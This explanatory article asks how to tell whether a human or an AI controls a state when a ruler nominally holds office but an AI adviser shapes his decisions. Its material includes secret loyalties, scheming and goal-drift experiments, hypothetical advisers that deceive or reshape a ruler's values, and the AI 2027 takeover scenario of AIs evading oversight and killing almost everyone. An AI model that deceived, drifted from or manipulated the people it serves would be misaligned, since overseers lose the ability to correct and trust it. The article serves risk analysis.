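# Hybrid outcomes where human control and AI control cannot be separated

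## What are hybrid outcomes of human and AI control?

A hybrid outcome is a future in which a few humans nominally hold power but artificial intelligence (AI) systems actually hold some or all of it. Writers on catastrophic risk from AI usually discuss two simpler futures. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its wishes. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain decisive, unchecked power over everyone else. A dictator who signs whatever his AI adviser puts in front of him fits neither description well, because people still obey him but his orders may serve goals he doesn't share.

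Both worries rest on the expectation that AI systems will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that their owners will be able to run them in very large numbers. Nobody has yet observed a takeover of either kind or a mixture of the two, so the case for taking hybrid outcomes seriously depends on arguments, invented scenarios and, to a lesser extent, a formal model that economists built to describe firms.

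The two takeovers correspond to two ways an AI system can do harm, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that the system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. Misuse means that a person uses the system to do harm that the person intends. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, described the pair as humans using AIs to do bad things and AIs autonomously deciding to do them, then proposed dropping the distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines misuse more narrowly, as harm that a user instructs the system to cause against the developer's intent. The difference matters if the head of an AI company trains his own system to help him seize a country. This is misuse under the wider definition, but arguably not under the narrower one, because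 he speaks for the developer.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the recognised right to decide, such as through an office, a vote or a veto. Effective control is the power to determine what is actually decided and done. Long before AI, some people had formal control without effective control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes shareholders who have little control over their directors, executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, and presidents who really control only a few of the decisions made in their name.

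Their model shows how this can happen without disobedience. A principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them for her. With probability *E* she learns for herself what each project is worth and picks her favourite, whose value is *B*. Otherwise she knows nothing, and if the agent has found out (probability *e*), he recommends the project he likes best. She approves it because a blind choice could be disastrous and because his favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of what hers is. Her expected payoff is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of her own inquiries.

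The agent therefore decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases. If the principal informs herself 10% of the time (*E* = 0.1) and the agent does so 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9), the agent decides 81% of cases, although the principal keeps the right to overrule him in every one. The same calculation applies when the agent is an AI.

### Two threat models in parallel

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. This scenario closely resembles the usual account of AI takeover. Both begin when people develop AI that outperforms humans at the skills needed to seize power, and both end with the AI seizing it. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seeks power for itself, whereas in a coup a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

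Human control and AI control can come about in much the same way. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Replacing those people with AI systems removes this check, whoever the systems serve. Both routes can also involve deception. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or group, and compare it with scheming, in which an AI conceals goals of its own. They say that scheming emerges unintended from training, while a power-seeking person instils a secret loyalty on purpose. A secretly loyal system could build the same loyalty into the systems it helps to design, until systems with that loyalty reach the army.

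The parallel holds only if the AI at the second step serves either itself or its human masters. It leaves out an AI that does some of each, and masters whose wishes the AI has shaped. Davidson and colleagues describe one mixed case, in which plotters have failed to align their AI without knowing it. They might stage a coup with systems that only pretend to share their goals, and the coup might succeed for a while, until those systems seize power themselves. Davidson and colleagues note that an obviously misaligned AI would be a less likely tool for a coup. In the mixed case an AI takeover follows a human one, but the interval between them is already a hybrid outcome, and it need not be short. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such an interval in the group's fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In the ending where AIs take over, they are on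 a path to power from about September 2027, but for at least several months company heads and politicians still argue about policy and give orders that the AIs obey.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), host Daniel Filan questioned whether a plotter would rely on an AI that might be working for itself. He argued that a company that gives its AI a secret loyalty learns that the AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI is hiding others. Davidson replied that an AI able to deceive is not necessarily inclined to, and that the company could hold back sophisticated tests that nobody had taught the AI to pass. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AIs can scheme without human help, because a large research effort can prepare a system for tests it could not figure out how to pass on the spot. Filan added that a company head who is 95% confident in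 his AI still runs a 5% risk of hastening a catastrophe, and has a comfortable life to lose.

Davidson granted part of this. Someone planning a coup would have to get his AI into the army and the administration faster than his rivals get theirs in, and a plotter who feared misalignment would hesitate to do that. But Davidson expects that, by default, companies will deploy their systems widely anyway because they will not worry much. If he is right, caution makes hybrid outcomes rarer but does not rule them out. The plotters who go ahead will also tend to be the ones who worried least about misalignment, and so had the least reason to check for it.

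*Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario that shows how similar purely human control and a hybrid outcome can be. (80,000 Hours treats power concentration separately from power-seeking AI takeover.) In the scenario, a government council directs all AI development in the United States, and a company called Apex supplies its AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems controlled by executives at Apex and a second company draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. The council has formal control, but the executives have effective control because the scenario stipulates that the AI works for them. If the systems had come to pursue something else while letting the executives believe they still worked for them, the proposals, briefings and votes could all look the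 same.

### Four test cases

A hypothetical ruler helps distinguish the possibilities. He took power in a medium-sized country through a coup, with the help of an AI system that then became his chief adviser. The AI reads the intelligence, drafts the decrees and runs much of the administration. He wanted power to make the country rich and his family safe. Ten years later, he signs a decree that gives half of the national electricity supply to new data centres, and the cities go dark at night. The decree is the same in every case below.

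In the case of the drifted adviser, the AI's goals have moved away from the ruler's over several upgrades, a process called goal drift. The AI now pursues computing power as an end in itself, but it recommends the decree as a route to national wealth. The ruler believes this because the AI's advice has served him well for years. He could refuse to issue the decree, and the ministries would obey him.

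The figurehead has no such option, because the AI runs the army's drones, the state payroll and the communications network, and would carry out the plan over his objection. It keeps him in the palace because citizens and foreign governments accept his signature. The plan would go ahead whether or not he understands his position.

The changed ruler proposes the decree himself, without needing the AI's advice. Years of daily conversation with the AI have altered what he cares about, and he now believes that the growth of machine intelligence is the purpose of his state. He knows the sacrifices the decree will require and sincerely supports it.

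The last case is a bargain between a ruler and an AI that harms everyone else. The ruler wants protection from his rivals and a long life, and the AI pursues computing power. Each knows the other's goal, and each could badly damage the other by ending the deal.

| Case | Who holds office | Who decides | Whose goals the decree serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted adviser | The ruler | The AI, for as long as he follows its advice | The AI's |
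| Figurehead | The ruler | The AI, with or without his consent | The AI's |
| Changed ruler | The ruler | The ruler, on values that the AI gave him | The AI's, and his own as they now stand |
| Bargain | The ruler | Both, since each needs the other | Both parties' |

Office is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the cases. The drifted adviser comes closest to Aghion and Tirole's agent, because the ruler can always reverse the recommendation but knows too little to do better. However, the model takes the fraction α as given, whereas goal drift lowers it without the ruler noticing. He keeps approving proposals that are worth less and less to him, and past some point he would do better to approve nothing. The model doesn't cover the figurehead, who can no longer reverse anything. With the changed ruler, α has risen because the subordinate has brought the ruler's aims closer to its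 own, whereas Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal might use recruitment and training to bring her subordinates' aims closer to hers.

The hardest case to classify is the ruler whose values have changed under an AI adviser's influence. He has everything he wants by the values he holds today, so the case looks like a human takeover, but he has lost by the values he held when he began the coup. Ministers, priests and spouses have always changed rulers' minds, so influence alone cannot be enough to transfer control. But an adviser that set out to give him his present convictions has done more than influence him, and any test of who is in control needs a rule for whether this transfers control to the adviser.

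The cases can also follow one another under one ruler. An adviser that has drifted may take over one ministry after another until the ruler is a figurehead, and he may be unable to say when it happened. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), argues that people in general might also lose their agency without a clear, dramatic moment, and that the loss might feel like a convenience. He says that once AI has shaped every option people see, they would no longer be in charge.

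### Why the label matters

Whether a hybrid is labelled a human takeover or an AI takeover affects which danger looks larger. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he calls rough, Davidson (2025) compares the two as separate cases and leans towards the view in the title. He counts vengefulness, sadism and the capacity for huge, stupid errors against the human. Against the AI, he argues that a takeover would imply that the effort to train it to accept human control had failed. He remarks in passing that a human who followed AI advice could avoid the errors as well as an AI could, which allows for a hybrid. A ruler who takes the advice on everything may avoid his own blunders, but once the adviser has drifted, the ruler's goals no longer shape the result either, and an estimate of the danger based on the character of tyrants is about the wrong party. The label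 also changes the probabilities. A forecaster who counts the four cases as human takeover will give that risk a higher probability than one who counts them as AI takeover, and someone who adds one forecaster's estimate for human takeover to the other's for AI takeover may count a single future twice or miss it.

The choice of safeguards also depends on the label. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by which actor has bad intent, because the defences differ. To prevent misuse, they would keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by restricting access, monitoring users and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). To address misalignment, they would improve the oversight of training, and then treat the AI as an untrusted insider whose actions need watching. They acknowledge that the areas overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person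 to help it smuggle out its weights. They expect that combining the defences from both sides will still be productive in such cases, though the combination may also call for specific measures.

Combining the defences seems sensible for the bargain, because stopping either party prevents the trade. It works less well in the other cases. Perfectly aligning the drifted adviser to its ruler would stop the drift but leave an ordinary, competently run dictatorship. In the case of the changed ruler, a monitor that checks whether the AI obeys its user would detect no disobedience, and one that looks for a malicious user would find a man whose aims came from the AI.

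Some safeguards obstruct both humans and AIs trying to seize power, so they can be used without knowing which is responsible. For example, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. But they concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, and all four cases begin after a leader has done so.

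## How can one tell whether a human or an AI is in control?

Deciding which of the four rulers is in control requires a test of effective control, and forecasters, philosophers and judges have proposed several. All of these tests imply that the AI controls the figurehead's country, but they give different results for the other three cases. Nobody has used them to measure an AI's control over a real government, so applying them here means reasoning from assumed facts.

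### Could the human overrule the AI?

Under the veto test, a ruler is in control if he could overrule or dismiss the AI if he tried. The ruler whose adviser has drifted passes, because the ministries would obey him if he refused to sign. The changed ruler also passes, because he could withdraw his own decree. The figurehead fails, because the AI would go ahead over his objection. In the bargain, the ruler and the AI each have a veto, but either would lose a lot by using it.

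The veto test is useful because it shows whether people could still undo a mistake. But a power that nobody uses may make no difference to events. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king can still overrule the Vizier, so he passes the test, but the Vizier decides on war and taxes. Aghion and Tirole's principal is in much the same position.

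Humans can also lack a veto because they chose to give it up. The draft suggests that the United States and China might have AIs enforce an agreement to respect each other's sovereignty, since neither can trust the other's leaders to keep their word. The agreement would be designed so that leaders who accepted it could not overrule the AIs later. The leaders would then fail the veto test, even though the AIs were carrying out their decision.

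The test is also ambiguous, since an order to stop can succeed because the AI is unable to resist it or because the AI chooses to obey. The draft uses the term "trust handoff" for when people put AI systems in a position where they could seize control if they tried. After that, a veto works only as long as the AIs allow it. Similarly, a nonprofit's board may one day try to fire a dishonest chief executive and find that it can't.

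The ruler with the drifted adviser may be in this position without knowing it. An AI that runs much of the administration might be able to stop his order from reaching the ministries. He would learn little by refusing a few small recommendations as a test, because an AI planning to seize power has reason to obey until it is ready, as the AIs do in the takeover ending of *AI 2027*.

### Whose aims predict the decisions?

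One test is whose thinking an outsider should study to predict what will be decided. Someone who wants to know whether a child king's realm will invade its neighbour should find out what the king's vizier thinks. *Types of Handoff to AIs* uses this test to explain a decision handoff, in which people let AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if humans still approve them. The humans' objections might well prevail if they raised any, but it still counts as a handoff if they simply go along with the AI systems' decisions.

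The draft's main example comes from the other ending of *AI 2027*, in which the leading American developer slows down. By July 2028, a large group of superintelligent systems called Safer-4 serves the United States. Its developers have aligned it to a document called the Spec, which tells it to obey a human Oversight Committee. Safer-4 negotiates and implements a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own, and the committee does not object. Committee members used to object, but each time Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. Although the committee passes the veto test, anyone trying to predict American policy would do better to study Safer-4.

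The drifted adviser is in control according to the prediction test. Someone who knew that it wanted computing power could have foreseen the decree, but someone who knew only that the ruler wanted national wealth probably could not. One could also predict what happens under the figurehead from the AI's aims. The test can't show who is in control in the case of the changed ruler, because he and the AI want the same thing and either's aims would lead to the same prediction. Predicting the bargain requires knowing both parties' aims, since the AI's desire for computing power explains the data centres but not the ruler's bodyguards and doctors.

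Shared aims also make early drift hard to detect. Suppose the AI makes 100 decisions, and in 95 of them its aims and the ruler's lead to the same choice. A forecaster who knows the AI's aims could predict all 100 correctly, but one who knows only the ruler's aims would still get 95. Ordinary forecasting errors could easily hide that five-decision difference.

A loyal AI is a counterexample to this test. A ruler might want his country to be rich and leave the means to an AI that shares this goal and understands economics far better than he does. An outsider should study the AI to predict whether the country will build a port or a railway. But the ruler still gets what he wants, and the outsider could study him just as well to predict the country's goal. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the outsider is predicting ends or means.

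In the comments on the draft, one reader objected that both kinds of handoff are, loosely speaking, unfalsifiable. Both come in degrees, so unless someone defines a threshold, nobody can show that a predicted handoff didn't happen. The reader added that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and that workers in general could expropriate shareholders, yet it would be odd to say that shareholders have handed trust to workers. Someone who claims that a very risky handoff is inevitable could, when challenged, retreat to the much weaker claim that AIs running the economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated. The author replied that the concepts are falsifiable but agreed that it would be good if they were easier to measure. The reader proposed asking instead how much oversight there is and how far people have concentrated power in a single AI.

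The objection is stronger against the idea of a trust handoff than against that of a decision handoff, because a trust handoff depends on what AIs could do in circumstances that may never arise. In principle, outsiders could check a claim about a decision handoff by writing down forecasts based on each party's aims and later counting which came true, but they may not know the AI's aims.

In the draft, the forecasting group expects most leaders to trust AIs too early and hand over decisions to them too late, though it says it isn't confident. If so, for a time humans would still make the decisions, but AIs would have the power to take over. The child king's situation is the reverse, since he no longer makes the decisions but can still overrule them.

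### Who sets goals and achieves them?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that discussions of losing control to AI often fail to define control. It defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also be ones that would not come about anyway, so someone whose goal is for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. The paper calls whoever sets the goals the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve them the "system". An entity can be a person, a company, a state or an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. The definition can therefore apply to both a human ruler and his AI adviser.

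Chin and colleagues set four conditions for an entity to be in control. The entity must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. Its system must have a working control loop, which repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. The system also needs requisite variety, a cybernetics term for enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, as a heating system needs enough power for a blizzard. If any parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must contribute to the entity's.

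The ruler with the drifted adviser can still set goals, but his control loop runs through an AI whose goal works against his. He has therefore lost control of national wealth, though he may still be able to get a road built or a minister dismissed. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver who steals the load he should deliver. The driver is in control because he gets what he wants, while his company has lost control of its deliveries. Like the driver, the adviser is in control, and it uses the ruler as part of its system for obtaining computing power.

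This account also explains why an unused veto may count for so little. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and hold that control depends on the second. A heater whose owner has capped its power to save fuel may fail in a cold spell that it could have handled at full power. Like the heater's power above the cap, the ruler's right to refuse the decree exists but goes unused.

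The figurehead can still set goals for his country, but he has no system that would carry them out. The AI, however, satisfies all four conditions. In the bargain, both parties are in control, each of its own goal. This is consistent because Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a particular entity and level of goal.

The changed ruler reliably achieves the goals he has now. Chin and colleagues do recognise a failure of goal setting in which new goals gradually displace better ones, as when extreme online content radicalises someone. This is a failure because the new goals are unattainable or threaten higher-level goals. If the changed ruler still wants above all to keep his family safe, and the blackouts endanger them, he has lost control. But if the goal of growing machine intelligence has replaced everything he used to put first, he satisfies all four conditions.

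The definition handles a ruler who delegates to a loyal AI better than the prediction test does. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directing every sheep, and a ruler can control his country's wealth without choosing between the port and the railway. But people can also meet the definition by having modest goals. If the figurehead gives up on government and devotes himself to the palace garden, he sets goals and achieves them, so he is in control of something, though not of the country. A useful claim about control therefore has to specify the goal and how reliably the ruler must achieve it. Chin and colleagues leave the required reliability to the context, so two observers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether he is in control.

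### Whose goals does the outcome satisfy?

A simpler test is to consider only the results and treat the party whose goals they satisfy as the one in control. By this standard, the AI controls the first two countries, since the decree gives it computing power and gives the ruler dark cities. The decree satisfies both parties in the case of the changed ruler, if we go by his present convictions, and in the bargain, because the ruler receives protection in return.

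But people can benefit from events they did nothing to bring about, as when a foreign company profits from the decree by selling chips to the new data centres. Conversely, a tyrant who makes every decision himself may ruin the country he hoped to enrich. Judging control by results alone would imply that he controlled nothing. Chin and colleagues would agree that he lost control of his country's wealth. However, they would not say that the chip company was in control, because they require the entity to act and do not count success that is due to chance alone.

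One can repair the test by asking what would have happened if a party's goals had been different. If the chip company had wanted to sell less, the ruler would have signed the same decree. If the drifted AI adviser had wanted gold instead of computing power, the ruler would probably have signed a decree about gold. If the ruler had wanted military glory instead of wealth, the AI could have recommended the same data centres as a way to win it. The decree therefore depends heavily on the AI's goals and only slightly on the ruler's, even though it needs his signature.

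Whether the changed ruler or the AI is in control depends on the period considered. The ruler would withdraw the decree if his convictions changed today, but would still propose it if the AI's goals changed today, so someone considering only the present would say that he is in control. However, he might never have acquired those convictions if the AI had started with different goals ten years ago, which is a reason to say that the AI is in control over the decade as a whole.

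### Who has lost power?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. He sets aside the possibility that some humans use AI to seize power, so applying his terms to hybrid outcomes extends them beyond the cases he had in mind.

He starts by distinguishing power over people from the power to do things. One party has power over another if it can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. If it has such power illegitimately, the other has lost power. But one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing any. An AI that develops a better way of mining, for example, may also make its owner richer. A growing ability to get things done is therefore not, by itself, evidence that humans are losing control.

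Bales describes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach directs the players without dominating them, because they consent and he acts for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, for example because they can no longer get food or form social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

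The mere ability to control people can amount to domination. After a trust handoff, AI systems might have this ability over almost everyone, and that would plausibly be domination even if they never used it. Bales concentrates on active domination, in which they do use it. The drifted adviser actively dominates its ruler because it gets him to sign a decree that harms his interests, although he feels no pressure. The figurehead's AI dominates him more openly.

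Whether the AI dominates the ruler in the bargain depends on what makes power illegitimate. On one view that Bales discusses, power over a person is not domination if it benefits him, whatever the motive, so an AI that simply paid people to work might not dominate them. Bales thinks that power exercised for any purpose other than the person's benefit is still domination, even if the person does benefit. The ruler in the bargain benefits, but the AI deals with him for its own ends. In the case of the changed ruler, it is also unclear whether to judge his interests by his old values or his new ones.

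The incapacitation is the same in all four cases, because the decree takes the same electricity from the same cities. It measures harm to the citizens and does not show who harmed them.

Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to a test of who is in control. Bales counts the whims of a single dictator as human influence. He also writes in a footnote that an AI shaping people's preferences and beliefs in order to influence civilisation would not be disenfranchising them, although it raises similar issues. Human influence therefore persists under the changed ruler. It apparently also persists under the ruler with the drifted adviser, because the AI works by giving him a false belief about what the decree will do. This is awkward for a test of control, because an AI could get every decree it wants by deceiving the ruler and would disenfranchise the country's people only once it started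 to override him. But Bales also says that disenfranchisement comes in degrees and that much of his discussion would carry over to manipulation, so he need not regard the deceived ruler's country as safe.

### How the law attributes control

Lawyers have long dealt with people who exercise power behind the scenes. Section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. Witney, writing on the duties of shadow directors, traces the definition to an Act of 1917, which did not yet use the name. The legal test is whether the directors habitually comply, even if they may be free to refuse, so it resembles the prediction test more than the veto test.

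Under the section, a person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors act on advice he gives in a professional capacity. The same goes for someone who gives instructions or advice under a statutory function, and for a government minister who gives guidance or advice as a minister. The exception for professional advice makes sense for a company's lawyer, because a board that always follows her advice on what the law permits can still decide for itself what the company should do.

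An AI is not a legal person, so the test can apply only by analogy. The drifted adviser would have a good case under the exception for advice, but it advises on every subject, including what the state should want, and extending the exception that far would leave little of the rule. The section also rules out only a finding based on advice alone, so a court could consider that the AI runs much of the administration. The figurehead fits the definition if he signs what the AI tells him to sign. The changed ruler doesn't, because he proposes the decree without instructions, and the ruler in the bargain doesn't, because he acts on terms he negotiated.

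International courts have disagreed about how much control makes one party responsible for another's actions. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges considered whether the United States was responsible for violations of humanitarian law by the contras, a rebel force it had financed, trained and equipped. They required "effective control", which here meant control of the particular operations in which the violations took place. General control over a force that depended heavily on the United States was not enough without evidence that the United States had "directed or enforced" the violations. The judges did hold the United States responsible for the acts of some Latin American operatives, whom American agents had paid, supervised and specifically instructed to carry out tasks such as mining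 Nicaraguan ports.

The ICTY (1999), the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, found this test unpersuasive in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić. One of its concerns was that states could escape responsibility by having private individuals do what officials should not do. The tribunal's alternative was "overall control", which is set out in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a page of extracts published by its successor body, the IRMCT. To have overall control of an organised armed group, a state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as provide money, training, equipment or operational support, but it need not order each operation. For an individual acting alone, the judges still required specific instructions or later public approval. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor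 v. Duško Tadić*, they concluded that Bosnian Serb forces had acted under Yugoslavia's overall control.

The choice between the two standards would matter most for acts that a ruler never signed. Suppose the drifted adviser cuts off the power to a provincial hospital without asking him. By analogy with the Nicaragua judgment, he isn't responsible unless he directed that operation, but under a standard like the one in Tadić he may well be, because he equipped the AI and takes part in planning its work. The ICTY's judges added in a 2001 appeal judgment that a group can choose its own means and tactics and still be under overall control, as long as it shares a strategy with the state. The drifted adviser only appears to share the ruler's strategy, so a court that knew the AI's real goal might find that even this looser standard isn't met.

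These analogies are limited because the judges were deciding who should be held responsible for an act, not whose wishes had prevailed. They could also take for granted which party was the patron and which was the client. A ruler pays for and equips his AI adviser, but the adviser organises and plans what his government does, so each could have overall control of the other.

### Where the criteria disagree

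The table shows who is in control in each case by each criterion. It leaves out incapacitation, which is the same in every case, and the Nicaragua standard, which matters mainly for acts that the ruler didn't order.

| Criterion | Drifted adviser | Figurehead | Changed ruler | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Ruler | AI | Ruler | Both |
| Prediction | AI | AI | No answer, since their aims coincide | Both |
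| Setting and achieving goals | AI | AI | Ruler, if nothing he values more suffers | Both |
| Goals satisfied | AI | AI | Both, by his present values | Both |
| Domination of the ruler | AI | AI | Depends on which values count | Disputed |
| Disenfranchisement | Ruler | AI | Ruler | Both |
| Shadow director | Ruler, if the exception for advice applies | AI | Ruler | Ruler |
| Overall control | Either | AI | Ruler | Either |

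In the figurehead's case, whether the AI is in control is a question of fact. An observer would have to establish that the AI would carry out the plan over the ruler's objection, which may be very hard from outside because a puppet and a willing ruler can sign the same documents. Whether an AI adviser is loyal or has drifted is also a question of fact, which depends on what the AI is pursuing. Many real disagreements about control would probably be factual too.

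The disagreement over the drifted adviser is different, because the case already stipulates the AI's aims and what would happen if the ruler refused. The ruler could stop the decree, and the AI's aims explain why he doesn't. More evidence would not settle which of them is really in control, because the word "control" covers both the ruler's ability to stop the decree and the AI's influence in producing it.

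The veto and the prediction test are equally good criteria for control, but they suit different purposes. As long as the veto works, the ruler can still reverse course, so someone who hopes to get the decree withdrawn should talk to the ruler. A foreign minister negotiating a treaty needs to predict what the country will do, and so should study the AI's aims. Declaring one criterion to be the test of true control would not change what either person should do.

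The case of the changed ruler combines both problems. Whether the AI set out to change his convictions is a factual question, and its records or training might contain evidence about it. Such evidence cannot settle whether his old or his new values should count as his own. In the case of the bargain, most of the apparent difficulty comes from asking which single party is in control when two are.

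The claim "the AI is in control" is too vague to test. A more useful claim is "the ruler could cancel this decree today, but next month he will sign whatever the AI recommends." It specifies the party, the decision and the date, so people could later find out if it was wrong.

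## How could an AI come to rule through a human figurehead?

A ruler could become a figurehead in two ways. An AI that began loyal could drift from his goals while he keeps giving it control of more ministries, or an AI with its own goals could keep him in office because his signature is useful to it. Researchers have measured drift in language models doing simulated office work, but the rest of the case depends on argument, history and two invented scenarios.

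### How a loyal AI could drift

Long tasks give an AI many chances to stray from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. Each model's instructions gave it one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its investments low. It then read news and emails that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score is φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>, where φ<sub>b</sub> is the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal without this pressure, and φ<sub>e</sub> is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

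When the instructions only stated the goal, models with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal. Another test was closer to what a ruler's adviser would face. The model had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 simulated quarters, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models strayed more by keeping shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones, so a ruler who checked only his adviser's new decisions could miss much of the drift.

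Newer models drift less under this pressure but can pick up drift from a predecessor. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and found almost no drift in the newer models over 30 quarters. They then had the same models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal consistently across the experiments.

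The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where almost all the newer models recovered. The assigned goal there was to rank insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A drift score therefore measures disobedience, whether or not it is harmful.

The direction in which a model drifts from its instructions seems to depend on what it already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks, with an instruction that favoured one value and code comments that argued for the opposite one. They ran each condition ten times. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini began with no violations but was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security.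 The other two agents rarely strayed in this pair of tests. The researchers warn that someone who can write to the code could exploit such preferences by inventing security concerns. By analogy, a courtier who controls what the ruler's AI reads might turn it against its instructions without altering the AI itself.

Retraining could also change an adviser. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly retrained two fairly small open models on their own initially safe answers. In the worst condition, one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and the other's from 31% to 97%. Their performance on mathematics and ordinary instructions remained intact, so a user who judged them by their work would have had no warning. However, training on randomly generated harmless prompts did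 not have this effect, and the tests counted refusals, which are weak evidence of a model's goals.

None of these experiments shows an AI acquiring a lasting goal of its own. Arike and colleagues say they tested only goals given in instructions, not goals that a model acquires in training. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls it "intent drift" when successive updates move an AI's priorities away from the intended ones. It cautions that if a model behaves differently when it thinks people are watching, that does not by itself establish drift across updates.

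Drift in an AI adviser could make a ruler a figurehead only if the AI stayed competent enough for the ruler to keep using it. A ruler would probably notice an adviser that broke down outright and replace it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports breakdowns of this kind in a simulated vending-machine business, where every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered.

Even an attentive government might not know how to recognise goal drift in its AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that military testing has no criterion for it. Officers want an agent to change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but they have no standard way to distinguish this from an agent pursuing a mistaken version of the commander's intent. The ruler whose decree diverts his cities' electricity to data centres has the same difficulty, because his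 AI can present the decree as an adaptation to events.

### Why an AI might keep a human in office

The Race ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) combines drift with rule through officials. In this fictional scenario, a company called OpenBrain develops a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 has learned to do what looks good to its developers, and Agent-4 knowingly works against them. Training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks, so aims that help with many tasks, such as gaining knowledge and influence, gradually become ends in themselves. AI Futures Project presents this as a guess and says researchers have no consensus about what goals early AGIs might have.

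The developers in the story cannot tell from Agent-3's behaviour whether it has absorbed its instructions properly, will behave differently when circumstances change, or is already plotting. The evidence against Agent-4 is stronger but still circumstantial, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals.

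By mid-2028, Agent-5 advises most senior officials. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the officials in charge almost always give it. They can put Agent-5 into the armed forces, waive regulations for its factories and sign agreements with China, all of which would be harder for an AI that holds no office. Their approval also gives its plans legitimacy. Generals accept weapons without human operators because officials and an AI adviser they trust say that China is building them too.

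The officials also provide cover for Agent-5. In December 2027, it could plausibly stage an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works within the political system and breaks the rules only when it is very confident that nobody will find out. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange for a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, to replace them. National leaders believe they have made peace, but the real compromise is between the two AIs. Consensus-1 still gets government permission to build in areas where people live, and a few months later it kills almost everyone.

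In the scenario, the AI has reasons to keep human officials only until nobody can resist it. How long that would take is a guess. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which produces a detailed story but doesn't show that its steps are likely.

### Kings and emperors who reigned without ruling

History offers better evidence that a powerless office holder can be worth keeping. The Merovingian dynasty reigned over the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until 751. In its last decades, the mayors of the palace, originally managers of the royal household, held most of the power. Charlemagne's biographer Einhard describes a long-haired king who sat on his throne and gave ambassadors the answers he had been taught. But Einhard served the family that had deposed the Merovingians, so he had a motive to make their kings look useless. Some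 surviving court judgments from the reign of Childebert III (694–711) went against the mayor's own sons.

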